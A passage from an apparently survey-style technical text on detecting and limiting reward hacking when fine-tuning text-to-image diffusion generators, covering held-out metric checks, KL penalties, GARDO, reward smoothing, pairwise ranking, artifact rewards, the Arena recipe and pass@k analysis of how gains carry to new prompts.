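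Policy gradients don't prevent hacking. The noise from the file-size rule, the written numbers, the malformed rackets and the stiff faces all came from methods without access to the reward's gradient. We don't yet know whether methods that use that gradient do more damage at the same reward. Comparing at equal distance from the base model would not settle this, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than selection does for the same gain. When they compared the two at equal reward, the true scores looked much more similar. A direct test would compare DRaFT with a policy gradient at several matched levels of reward, with people as judges.

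### Checking with scores left out of training

The easiest way to detect hacking is to evaluate the images with a metric that the generator never trained on. If the training reward keeps rising while the other metric stalls or falls, the generator has probably begun to exploit the reward. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the check. They also trained on PickScore and measured HPSv2, which rose from 0.270 to 0.288. Training on HPSv2 itself raised it to 0.347, about four times as much. Some of the extra gain may come from exploiting HPSv2, and some may reflect real qualities that PickScore doesn't reward.

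A check of this kind catches only errors that the two scores don't share. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the same version of CLIP, so they probably share many. Chen's Flow-GRPO run shows how much the choice of check matters:

| Measure | Base model | Flow-GRPO, trained on HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align (visual quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 |
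| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 5.888 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 |

A developer who checked only ImageReward and Q-Align would have thought the run was successful and missed that the generator had become much worse at drawing the requested objects, which GenEval would have shown. It helps to include at least one check of a different kind from the reward, such as an object detector when the reward is a preference model, and one that compares the generated pictures with each other.

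A score can also fall for reasons other than reward exploitation. When Janus-Pro was trained with the detector as its reward, its HPS score fell partly because its scenes became simpler, which may not matter to a developer who wants clear pictures of single products. The drop shows that training had a downside but doesn't establish that the generator exploited the detector.

General vision-language models make more independent judges because they didn't learn from the same preference data, but they have weaknesses too. GPT-4o rated all four small Janus-Pro generators more realistic than the base model, even though their pictures contained fused bodies and duplicated limbs. In the DiT-Reward runs, GPT-5 and Gemini graded each picture separately, so neither could detect that the pictures were becoming more alike.

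### Checking with people

Human judges are the natural final check, because most rewards are meant to predict what people want. In *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators compared a steered picture with a baseline picture for each prompt kept out of training. Without knowing which was which, they chose the better one or marked the two as about the same. Their judgments confirmed that the rise in the reward reflected a real improvement.

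Such a result shows that the steered generator beats the baseline, but not that training stopped at the right time. On Gao's curve, a model well past its peak still has a higher true score than the original. Finding the peak requires judgments at many checkpoints, and neighbouring checkpoints differ little. It takes about 2,400 judgments to distinguish a 52% preference from an even split with 95% confidence. Doing this at 18 checkpoints, the number GPT-5 and Gemini judged for DiT-Reward, would take more than 43,000. A practical compromise is to ask people only about checkpoints from the stretch of training where automatic scores start to disagree.

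The question and the layout of the test also limit what people can detect. Someone comparing two portraits may prefer the glossier one and never learn that the generator gives every portrait the same face. Chen and colleagues avoided this by showing evaluators whole sets of pictures. Quick comparisons can repeat the bias that skewed the reward model, since people who chose vivid pictures when labelling may choose them again when judging. Asking separately about realism, anatomy and match with the prompt makes people less likely to overlook a malformed hand in an attractive picture.

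## Combining rewards and limiting exploitation

A developer who sees a generator exploiting its reward can stop training early, but that also gives up any real improvement still to come. Researchers have looked for ways to train longer without this exploitation. Some methods limit how much the generator can change, some adjust how the update uses the score, and others add rewards for qualities the main reward misses.

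### The KL penalty

The KL penalty charges the generator for every departure from the base model, good or bad. Liu and colleagues measured its effect by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without it on three different rewards. They scored each version on its own task, then used the varied DrawBench prompts to check for distortion (DeQA) and predicted preference (ImageReward):

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
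|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the two hand-written rewards, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely lowered the final score. The PickScore results look equally good in the table with or without the penalty, but without it the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. The table doesn't show this loss of variety because both measures score one picture at a time.

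Generators trained with the penalty reached about the same rewards as those trained without it and made better pictures, so the penalty does more than stopping training early would. They needed longer training to reach those rewards, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

The penalty can slow learning considerably. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 28% to 77% without a penalty, but only to 56% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 41% with $\beta = 0.04$, the strength that Liu's team used for GenEval.

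### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

GARDO reduces this cost by applying the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. If the reward ranks two pictures correctly, there is no need to hold the generator back from the better one. To find the doubtful cases, the program compares the training reward with $K$ other reward models that the generator isn't trained on:

$$U(x_i) = w\big(r(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w\big(r_k(x_i)\big)$$

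Here $w$ is the share of the batch that picture $x_i$ beats on a given score. The published version uses two outside models, the LAION aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a sign beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its value of $U$ is $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, which suggests the text score is missing something. A sign that beats 95%, 90% and 80% on the three scores gets 0.10. The program penalizes only the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest values.

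When the generator has moved a set distance or trained for a set number of steps, GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator, and the penalty then measures distance from that copy. This limits how fast the generator changes more than how far it moves overall, which lets training continue but also lets slow drift accumulate.

A third component protects variety. An image network called DINOv3 measures how much each picture differs from the most similar one in its group. The program multiplies the picture's advantage by that difference only if the advantage is positive, so a bad picture gains nothing from being unusual. If two pictures are equally good but one differs three times as much from its nearest neighbour, that one gets three times the weight.

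He and colleagues compared several versions after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Higher numbers are better in every column:

| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
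| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3. HPSv3 is a useful outside check because, unlike the aesthetic score and ImageReward, it isn't used to choose which pictures to penalize. GARDO still did some harm by this measure, ending below both the base model and the version with a penalty on every picture. The three rank in the same order on PickScore, which GARDO doesn't use either. The variety score is less independent because it relies on the kind of feature distance that GARDO rewards. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the simplest fix for exaggerated advantages, helped only a little.

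On the text task, GARDO scored 0.92 after 600 steps, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary penalty and 0.93 for no penalty. Its HPSv3 score was 9.75, close to the base model's 9.70.

He and colleagues also tried adding the outside models' scores to the reward for the text task, with a weight of 0.8 on the text score and 0.1 on each of the other two. The generator then took much longer to learn to write text, because it was also being trained to raise two scores that had little to do with lettering. GARDO avoids that competition by using the outside models only to flag pictures. But it can't detect an exploit that also raises the outside scores, and the developer needs suitable outside models to use it.

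### Training on real pictures alongside the reward

The KL penalty compares the steered generator with the base model on pictures that the steered generator makes. This is a weak safeguard for very unusual pictures, because the base model had few or no similar examples in training and its predictions there may be poor. Another approach continues the base model's original training on captioned pictures while the reward steers the generator:

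$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \text{data}}\big[\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual reward, and the second is the ordinary training loss on real pictures. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

The second term is lowest when the generator can still produce the whole range of pictures in the data. A generator that draws only glossy portraits does badly on landscapes and pencil sketches, so the term discourages a collapse into one style. It also limits exploits indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and a generator that still assigns probability to real pictures likely has less left for strange ones. Computing the term doesn't require running a copy of the base model, which saves memory.

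The choice of pictures now affects the result, because dull snapshots pull the generator towards similar images even if the reward favours something better. A developer without suitable photographs can use pictures that the base model made before steering, but these carry over the base model's faults. The policy gradient run that people ranked first in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 comparison included a term of this kind, but the comparison can't isolate its effect.

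### Smoothing the reward

Methods that follow the reward's gradient face a particular danger. Neural networks can change their output sharply in response to tiny changes in an image, as when faint noise makes a classifier mistake one animal for another. A gradient leads straight to such changes. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a case of this problem. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces a picture's score with the worst score among very similar pictures:

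$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how far the search extends. Checking every nearby picture is impossible, so the program takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and uses the score there. Suppose one picture scores 0.90 but drops to 0.40 after a barely visible change, while another scores 0.80 and never drops below 0.75 under changes that small. The first picture has the higher ordinary reward, but the second ranks higher under the smoothed reward.

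RSA-FT also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then computes the update from there. This favours weights that still work after small changes. The reward model needs no retraining, but each update needs extra gradient calculations.

To test the idea, Kim and Sim steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 and tracked how steeply the reward fell around the generated pictures. As the reward became steeper, PickScore decreased, with a correlation of −0.80. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because both quantities could change during training for other reasons.

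They then added RSA-FT to existing gradient methods, including AlignProp, another method that sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. The table gives PickScore on the HPSv2 test prompts for generators trained on HPSv2:

| Generator and method | Base model | Ordinary gradient | With RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp | 20.55 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRaFT-LV | 20.55 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
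| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL | 20.55 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 22.56 | 22.66 | 23.08 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL | 22.40 | 22.37 | 22.41 |

RSA-FT improved every pair, but by widely varying amounts. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the AlignProp gain implies that people would choose the new picture about 79% of the time, compared with 51% for the gain on Stable Diffusion 3, the newest generator in the table. HPSv2 scores also rose with RSA-FT, so the method wasn't simply training the generators less. However, PickScore and HPSv2 share a starting network and may share some errors. The human comparison had only 17 evaluators, which Kim and Sim consider too few for firm conclusions.

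### Ranking pictures in pairs

Another remedy changes how pictures in a group compete. Wang and colleagues replace each picture's score with its win rate against the rest of its group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big(x_i \succ x_j\big)$$

The reasoning successor to UnifiedReward decides each comparison. With evenly spaced scores, win rates give the same advantages as before, but they make a difference when one score stands out:

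| Raw score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| 0.801 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.802 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.830 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

Win rates reduce the influence of the last picture, whose score may be unusually high because it exploits the reward. But they also exaggerate the small differences between the other three pictures' scores.

Wang's team trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with different rewards. With HPSv2, the pictures became heavily oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward scores, they drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The paired version showed neither problem. To separate the effect of ranking from that of the new judge, the researchers also trained a version that used UnifiedReward's scores only to rank the pictures. They tested all versions on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 detailed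 prompts:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues call the switch to ranking the key stabilizing factor. Their sample pictures support this, since ranking by UnifiedReward's own scores already reduced the dark style considerably. But ranking alone accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points that the full method gains over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench, and the better judge accounts for the rest. A developer who only has scores can still convert them to win rates without extra resources, but shouldn't expect the whole improvement.

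Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the UniGenBench pictures. On a sample of 400 judgments, it matched the majority of five annotators 83% of the time. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts during training, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random errors are easier to tolerate than a consistent bias, though, because a bias would push the generator in one direction.

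The added time is manageable for small groups. With eight pictures per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 pictures it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

Pairwise ranking can also be combined with other rewards. Adding a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, raised the UniGenBench result slightly, to 70.02, but lowered all four image-quality scores. The researchers saw no obvious reward hacking, although using plain CLIP as the only reward did great damage in other experiments.

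### A small reward for malformed objects

None of these changes adds information that the reward lacks. If a detector gives the same score to an intact tennis racket and a bent one, neither a penalty nor a ranking will train the generator to straighten the frame. Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward to cover such faults.

The vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, stayed unchanged, and about 200 labelled pictures were used to improve the question it was asked. The first version asked, in slightly broken English, whether the image had artefacts that looked unrealistic. In each round, an automatic procedure collected pictures that the model misjudged, generated explanations of the errors and rewrote the question to address them. It kept the versions under which the model gave the highest probability to the correct labels. The final version lists flaws to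 look for, such as irregular lighting, misplaced objects and bad blending, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

The reward is the probability of "no", relative to "yes" and "no" together:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the picture scores 0.75.

On the 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures, ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher in 161 cases, tied twice and was wrong in 39. That gives it an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers. It then joined the other rewards in training. The table shows GPT-4o's grades for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro generator, whose base version scored 0.547 for realism and 0.553 for looks:

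| Main reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Looks | Looks with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Realism improved with every reward, most of all with HPS, which had made the images less realistic than the base model's. Aesthetic ratings fell whenever the reward included HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. If so, the lower ratings partly reflect a correction of that exaggeration. With most rewards, the images matched the prompt about as well as before. Realism also improved with every reward on the 1-billion-parameter generator.

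This is a large effect for about 200 labels. The main doubt is whether GPT-4o is a reliable judge, since its realism grades had also risen for generators that still drew malformed bodies. People would need to count the faults to find out how many the new reward removed.

### The Arena recipe

Arena's recipe, published in October 2026, combines several of these ideas on much larger generators. Ban and colleagues start with a preference reward, either PickScore or the model they trained on about 5 million votes. They add a checklist reward for requested content, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. Both rewards can encourage clutter. For example, given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained with these two rewards drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

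A third reward therefore checks for things that shouldn't be there. Its questions cover explicit exclusions, the background, the requested style and prominent objects that nobody asked for. If it were applied to every prompt, it would penalize reasonable choices, such as flowers beside a country road. So Gemini 3.1 Pro first sorts the prompts by how much freedom they leave, and only the strict ones (31%) get the third reward. A request for a pixel-art spaceship with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and they agreed with Gemini about which were strict 89.5% of the time.

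The three rewards use different scales, so the program standardizes each one over the current batch, much as the group-relative update does within a group. It then adds the three standardized values $z$ with equal weights.

Before adding them, it can cancel the preference reward. The researchers examined 205 failures of a generator trained with the three rewards and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled lettering, and it turned requested illustration styles into glossy photographs. For each exploit they wrote a detector, which is a fixed question to a vision-language model. The lettering detector checks every picture. The photograph detector runs only when the prompt asks for another style, and compares the picture with the base model's version. If either finds a violation, the program sets $v = 1$, and otherwise $v = 0$. The preference value becomes

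$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\, 0)$$

A picture that fails the detector's check loses any positive preference value but keeps a negative one. Passing the check adds no reward. The obvious alternative is to standardize the detector's result and add it as a fourth reward. If 80% of pictures pass, a pass would then add 0.5 and a violation would subtract 2.

Suppose three pictures for a strict prompt have the same checklist value, 0.4, and the same value for the third reward, 0.2:

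| Picture | Preference value | Total without a detector | Total with the veto | Total with an added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, with garbled lettering | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Attractive and clean | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Dull and clean | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The garbled picture scores highest without a detector, but the veto puts the attractive clean picture first and leaves the garbled one with only its content score. The added reward also puts the attractive picture first, but it ranks the dull picture above the striking one and raises the score of every picture that passes. A generator could get that increase by avoiding lettering altogether, even where a sign would improve the scene.

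The last step combines two finished generators, one trained without the detectors and one with them, by averaging the changes that training made to their weights. This needs no further training.

### Results on two generators

Ban and colleagues steered FLUX.2-dev with each version of the recipe, and two vision-language models compared its pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. A value of 0.5 means no preference:

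| Rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena's model | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena's model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Content checklist only | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| With the third reward on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| With the detectors as vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
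| Average of the last two generators | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

Training with the preference reward alone brought no clear gain. The generator left out more and more of the requested content as training went on, even though its scores for appearance from Arena's model held up. Training with the checklist reward alone made the images clearly worse, with washed-out detail and missing scenery. Training with both rewards produced better results than the base model, which is good evidence that each reward limits the damage caused by the other.

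Combining rewards isn't enough by itself. The researchers also tried a published recipe that trains in five stages on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with GenEval and text rewards added in two of the stages. Gemini chose the resulting model's images over the base model's only 29% of the time. The recipe has several rewards for overall appeal and prompt match, but no detailed checklist for each prompt and no reward that targets unwanted additions.

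Separate tests changed one part of the Arena recipe at a time. These are the win rates with Gemini as the judge:

| Design choice | Arena's model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Third reward on all prompts | 0.605 | 0.520 |
| Third reward on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Detectors as vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Vetoes on all prompts | 0.559 | 0.570 |
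| Vetoes only where relevant | 0.635 | 0.571 |

The evidence is strongest for the veto, which beat the added reward by 9 to 17 percentage points with both preference models and both judges. The added reward did even worse than using no detectors, which scored 0.642 with Arena's model. Limiting the third reward to strict prompts also helped in all four comparisons, but one gain was only 0.6 points.

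The case for using detectors at all is weaker. Adding them as vetoes left the overall win rate about the same (0.635 with them, 0.642 without). The generator trained with detectors won more often because of clean text and faithful content, and the one trained without them because of composition and style. The two lost to the base model on mostly different prompts, which is probably why averaging their weights helped. Averaging the two generators gave 0.660 with Arena's model and 0.626 with PickScore, compared with 0.644 and 0.561 for averaging two saved versions from the same run. Only the PickScore difference is clearly larger than the margin of error.

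Prompt quality also affected the result. Before training, Gemini 3.5 Flash removed requests to edit a picture, very short prompts, prompts that depend on obscure names, and prompts not in fluent English. A generator trained on 10,000 filtered prompts scored 3.6 percentage points higher than one trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts. The gap is modest, but the filtered set did at least as well with a tenth as many prompts. With PickScore and the full recipe, training on only 1,000 filtered prompts gave a win rate of 0.615, close to the 0.626 from the larger set.

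On a second generator, Ideogram 4, the preference reward made images worse, with a win rate of only 0.266 using Arena's model. Adding the checklist raised the win rate to 0.401, and adding the third reward raised it to 0.553. These runs also needed a reward for text because steering had harmed the generator's lettering. A vision-language model transcribed the text in each picture without seeing the prompt, and the reward gave half its weight to exact matches and half to partial ones. The researchers saw no clear exploits in the result and added no detectors.

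All these comparisons have the same weaknesses. Each version was trained with only one random seed, so a lucky run could account for some of the smaller differences. The researchers also saved five checkpoints from each run and used the same 1,000 prompts both to pick the best one and to report its results, which makes every figure a little too high. The judges are models, and their scores sometimes differed on which preference reward worked better.

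Votes by visitors to Arena's website are stronger evidence. The visitors compared pictures without knowing which generator had made them:

| Generator | Arena score before steering | Arena score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 69-point gain for FLUX.2-dev means people would choose the steered version over the base model about 60% of the time. This is between the rates from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini judgments. Ideogram 4's gain corresponds to about 53% and is only slightly larger than the uncertainty, but it put the generator ahead of every open model on the leaderboard at the time.

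These votes support the recipe as a whole, but they don't show that each part helps. FLUX.2-dev reached 1190 with the three rewards alone, and adding both the detectors and the averaging raised its score by 12 points, which is within the margin of error. The evaluation also favors the recipe, because Arena's preference model learned from earlier votes on the same site and the training prompts came from the site's users.

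### Exploits without a detector

Both of Arena's detectors target faults that people had already found in a finished generator. A new exploit gets its full reward until someone notices it, and blocking the known ones may make others more common. GARDO doesn't need a description of the fault, but it needs outside models that score the picture lower, so it will miss glossy skin if all of those models give it high scores too.

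The generator can also learn to exploit a detector. The veto adds no reward once a picture passes, but if the vision-language model overlooks a malformed letter, the picture keeps its preference reward and training makes similar letters more likely. This is a realistic risk, since general models such as GPT-5 missed most malformed characters in Zhu and colleagues' tests. ArtifactReward is more exposed because it directly rewards higher scores and ranked the faulty picture first in 39 of 202 pairs.

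Relying on one model for several checks adds to the risk. In the Arena recipe, Qwen3.6-27B answers the checklist, the questions about unwanted additions and the detector questions, and Arena's preference model is a fine-tuned version of the same model. A fault that Qwen misses could pass all four checks. Using PickScore for the preference reward, or a different model for the detectors, would make it less likely that every check misses the same fault. People haven't checked the content questions for errors, so a badly written question can reward the wrong thing throughout training.

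It's also unclear which remedy for reward hacking works best, because the researchers used different generators, rewards and measures, and most of their results depend on automatic scores. A fair comparison would apply each remedy to the same generator and reward, train well past the point where hacking normally begins, and have people judge the images throughout training.

Until then, developers can inspect the failures, write a detector for each recurring fault, and train again, as Ban's team did once. Each round requires another full training run and an inspection of the new generator's failures.

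## How far steering carries beyond the training prompts

Developers steer a generator on a fixed list of prompts, but users type prompts that aren't on the list, so steering helps them only if its effects carry over. A higher average score on new prompts may mean that the generator does more often what it could already do, or that it succeeds at something it never managed before. Unwanted changes, such as a cartoon style or a loss of variety, can also carry over.

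Test prompts also differ in how new they are. "A cup left of an umbrella" may be missing from the training list even though cups, umbrellas and the word "left" appear in other prompts there. A prompt about an object that never appeared in training is a harder test.

### New animals, objects and activities

Black and colleagues ran some of the first tests of whether steering carries over to new prompts in 2023. Language models trained to follow instructions almost entirely in English had also improved in other languages, which was hard to explain, and the team wanted to know whether image generators would behave similarly. Fan and colleagues, working at about the same time, had mostly trained a separate generator for each prompt, which leaves little room to test this.

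The team steered their generator with the LAION aesthetics predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as training prompts. During training, they tracked its average score on 38 other animals and on 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a coffee cup. The gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. They published these results as curves without exact figures.

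This reward makes it fairly easy for the gain to carry over, because the predictor ignores the prompt and favours pictures that look like art. A generator can raise its score for a toaster by drawing it in the style it learned on animals, without learning anything about toasters. The weaker result on objects suggests that the new style was still partly tied to animals.

A reward for matching the prompt is harder to satisfy, because the right picture differs from one prompt to the next. For this reward, Black and colleagues trained on 135 prompts, which combined the same 45 animals with three activities. Their sample pictures include a capybara washing dishes, where only the animal is new, and a duck taking an exam, where only the activity is new. The samples show that the trained generator can draw such scenes, but not how often it gets them right or whether the base model could already draw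 them.

### Better odds or a new ability

Answering those questions takes many pictures per prompt, from both the base model and the trained one. In their November 2026 study of Flow-GRPO, Zhang and Liu borrowed a measure called pass@k from research on language models that write code. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ pictures for a prompt is correct. If a model makes $n$ pictures and $m$ of them are correct, the estimate is

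$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ pictures picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. If 2 of 32 pictures are correct, a single picture has a 6% chance of being correct. For eight pictures, the fraction is $(24 \times 23)/(32 \times 31)$, or 0.56, so the chance that at least one is correct is 44%.

Averaged over several prompts, pass@k reveals differences that an ordinary success rate hides. Take two skills, each tested with two prompts and 32 pictures per prompt:

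| Correct pictures | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for each prompt | 25% | 93% | 100% |
| 16 for one prompt, none for the other | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Both skills have a success rate of 25%. In the top row, a user who makes 32 pictures will get a correct one for either prompt. In the bottom row, extra attempts don't help with one of the prompts.

Zhang and Liu call training "sharpening" when it makes existing successes more frequent. They apply the term to a skill if the base model can match one picture from the trained model with 32 or fewer of its own, and if training raises pass@32 by at most two percentage points. They call a skill "unlocked" if 32 pictures from the base model can't match one from the trained model. Skills that fall between the two are "mixed".

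### Six skills on 553 new prompts

They applied this test to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the released model that Flow-GRPO had trained on the GenEval reward. Both models made 32 pictures for each of the 553 official GenEval prompts, starting from the same noise. None of these prompts is among the 33,199 different prompts in the training set, although the training set covers the same 80 kinds of object. A picture counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object:

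| Skill | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Trained pass@32 | Base pictures needed to match one trained picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Arrangement | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | More than 128 |
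| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 31 |

Training improved the top four skills, and the gains carried over to new prompts surprisingly well, given how little some of these skills appeared in training. The training set has no single-object prompts, so the gain from 0.84 to 0.98 on those prompts came entirely from training on other skills. Counting had only 160 different training prompts, which the program repeated many times, but the success rate on new counting prompts still rose from 0.55 to 0.94.

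These four skills are a poor test of whether training can create a new ability, because the base model could already solve all but six of their 353 prompts within 32 attempts.

Arrangement is the only skill where training let the model solve prompts that the base model failed even after many attempts. The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 arrangement prompts, while the trained model got an average of 93% of its pictures right on those same prompts. With 128 attempts per prompt, the base model's chance of at least one success reached only 0.89, below the trained model's 0.94 with a single picture. The base model failed all 128 attempts on 11 arrangement prompts, which the trained model solved 92% of the time.

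A run of 128 failures doesn't prove that a success is impossible. It shows, with 95% confidence, that the base model succeeds less than 2.3% of the time. Zhang and Liu therefore put more weight on another comparison, which groups the prompts by how often the base model succeeded and gives the trained model's success rate for each group:

| Correct base pictures out of 32 | Arrangement prompts | All other prompts |
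|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If training only made existing successes more frequent, the prompts with the lowest success rates before training should still have the lowest rates afterward. This held for the other five skills, but for arrangement, a prompt's initial success rate made almost no difference to its final one.

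On arrangement prompts, the base model failed mostly at layout. It made 128 pictures for each of the 31 unsolved prompts, and 28% of them contained both objects, but only 5% of those had the objects in the requested positions. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures and the right arrangement in none. After training, 98% of the pictures that contained both objects for these 31 prompts had them in the requested positions.

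The results for attribute binding are mixed. Eight pictures from the base model are about as likely to include a success as one picture from the trained model, as in sharpening. But pass@32, the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 attempts, also rose by eight points. The trained model had at least one success on nine of the ten prompts that the base model never solved, although its average success rate across the ten was only 24%.

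Results for lettering are also mixed. On Zhang and Liu's 200 lettering prompts, twelve pictures from the base model did as well as one from the model trained with the text reward, but training also raised pass@32 from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the 42 strings that the base model never got right, the trained model got 37 right at least once. "Mitochondria Powerhouse" was one of the five that both models missed. Pass@32 rose more for strings of 17 or more characters (0.26) than for those of 13 or fewer (0.11), because the base model had more room to improve on long strings.

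The bottom row of the GenEval table covers all 553 prompts. On average, one picture from the trained model scores as well as the best of 31 from the base model, but no single skill has a figure close to 31. This average could mislead a developer into training a new model to improve counting, when generating eight pictures with the base model and letting the detector choose the best would work about as well.

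### How practice on one prompt helps another

A group-relative update can't teach the right arrangement from a group of pictures that are all arranged wrongly. The trained model must therefore have learned to solve the hardest prompts from its successes on other prompts. This is possible because one set of weights $\theta$ draws the pictures for every prompt. A small update on prompt $c$ changes the probability of a denoising path $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ by approximately

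$$\Delta \log p_\theta(\tau' \mid c') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau' \mid c')^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta J(c)$$

Here $J(c)$ is the average reward for prompt $c$ and $\eta$ is the size of the update. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on $c$ makes that path for $c'$ more likely. If the gradients are at right angles, training on $c$ doesn't change the path's likelihood.

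Arrangement prompts probably fail for a shared reason, which is that words such as "left" have little influence on the base model's layouts. When a base picture contained both objects, they were in the correct positions only 21% of the time for "left of" and "right of", compared with 62% for "above". Each success on one of these prompts then changes the weights in a way that also helps with the others. By contrast, when the base model draws a purple bear as a toy, it misinterprets one phrase, and training on other prompts does not correct this.

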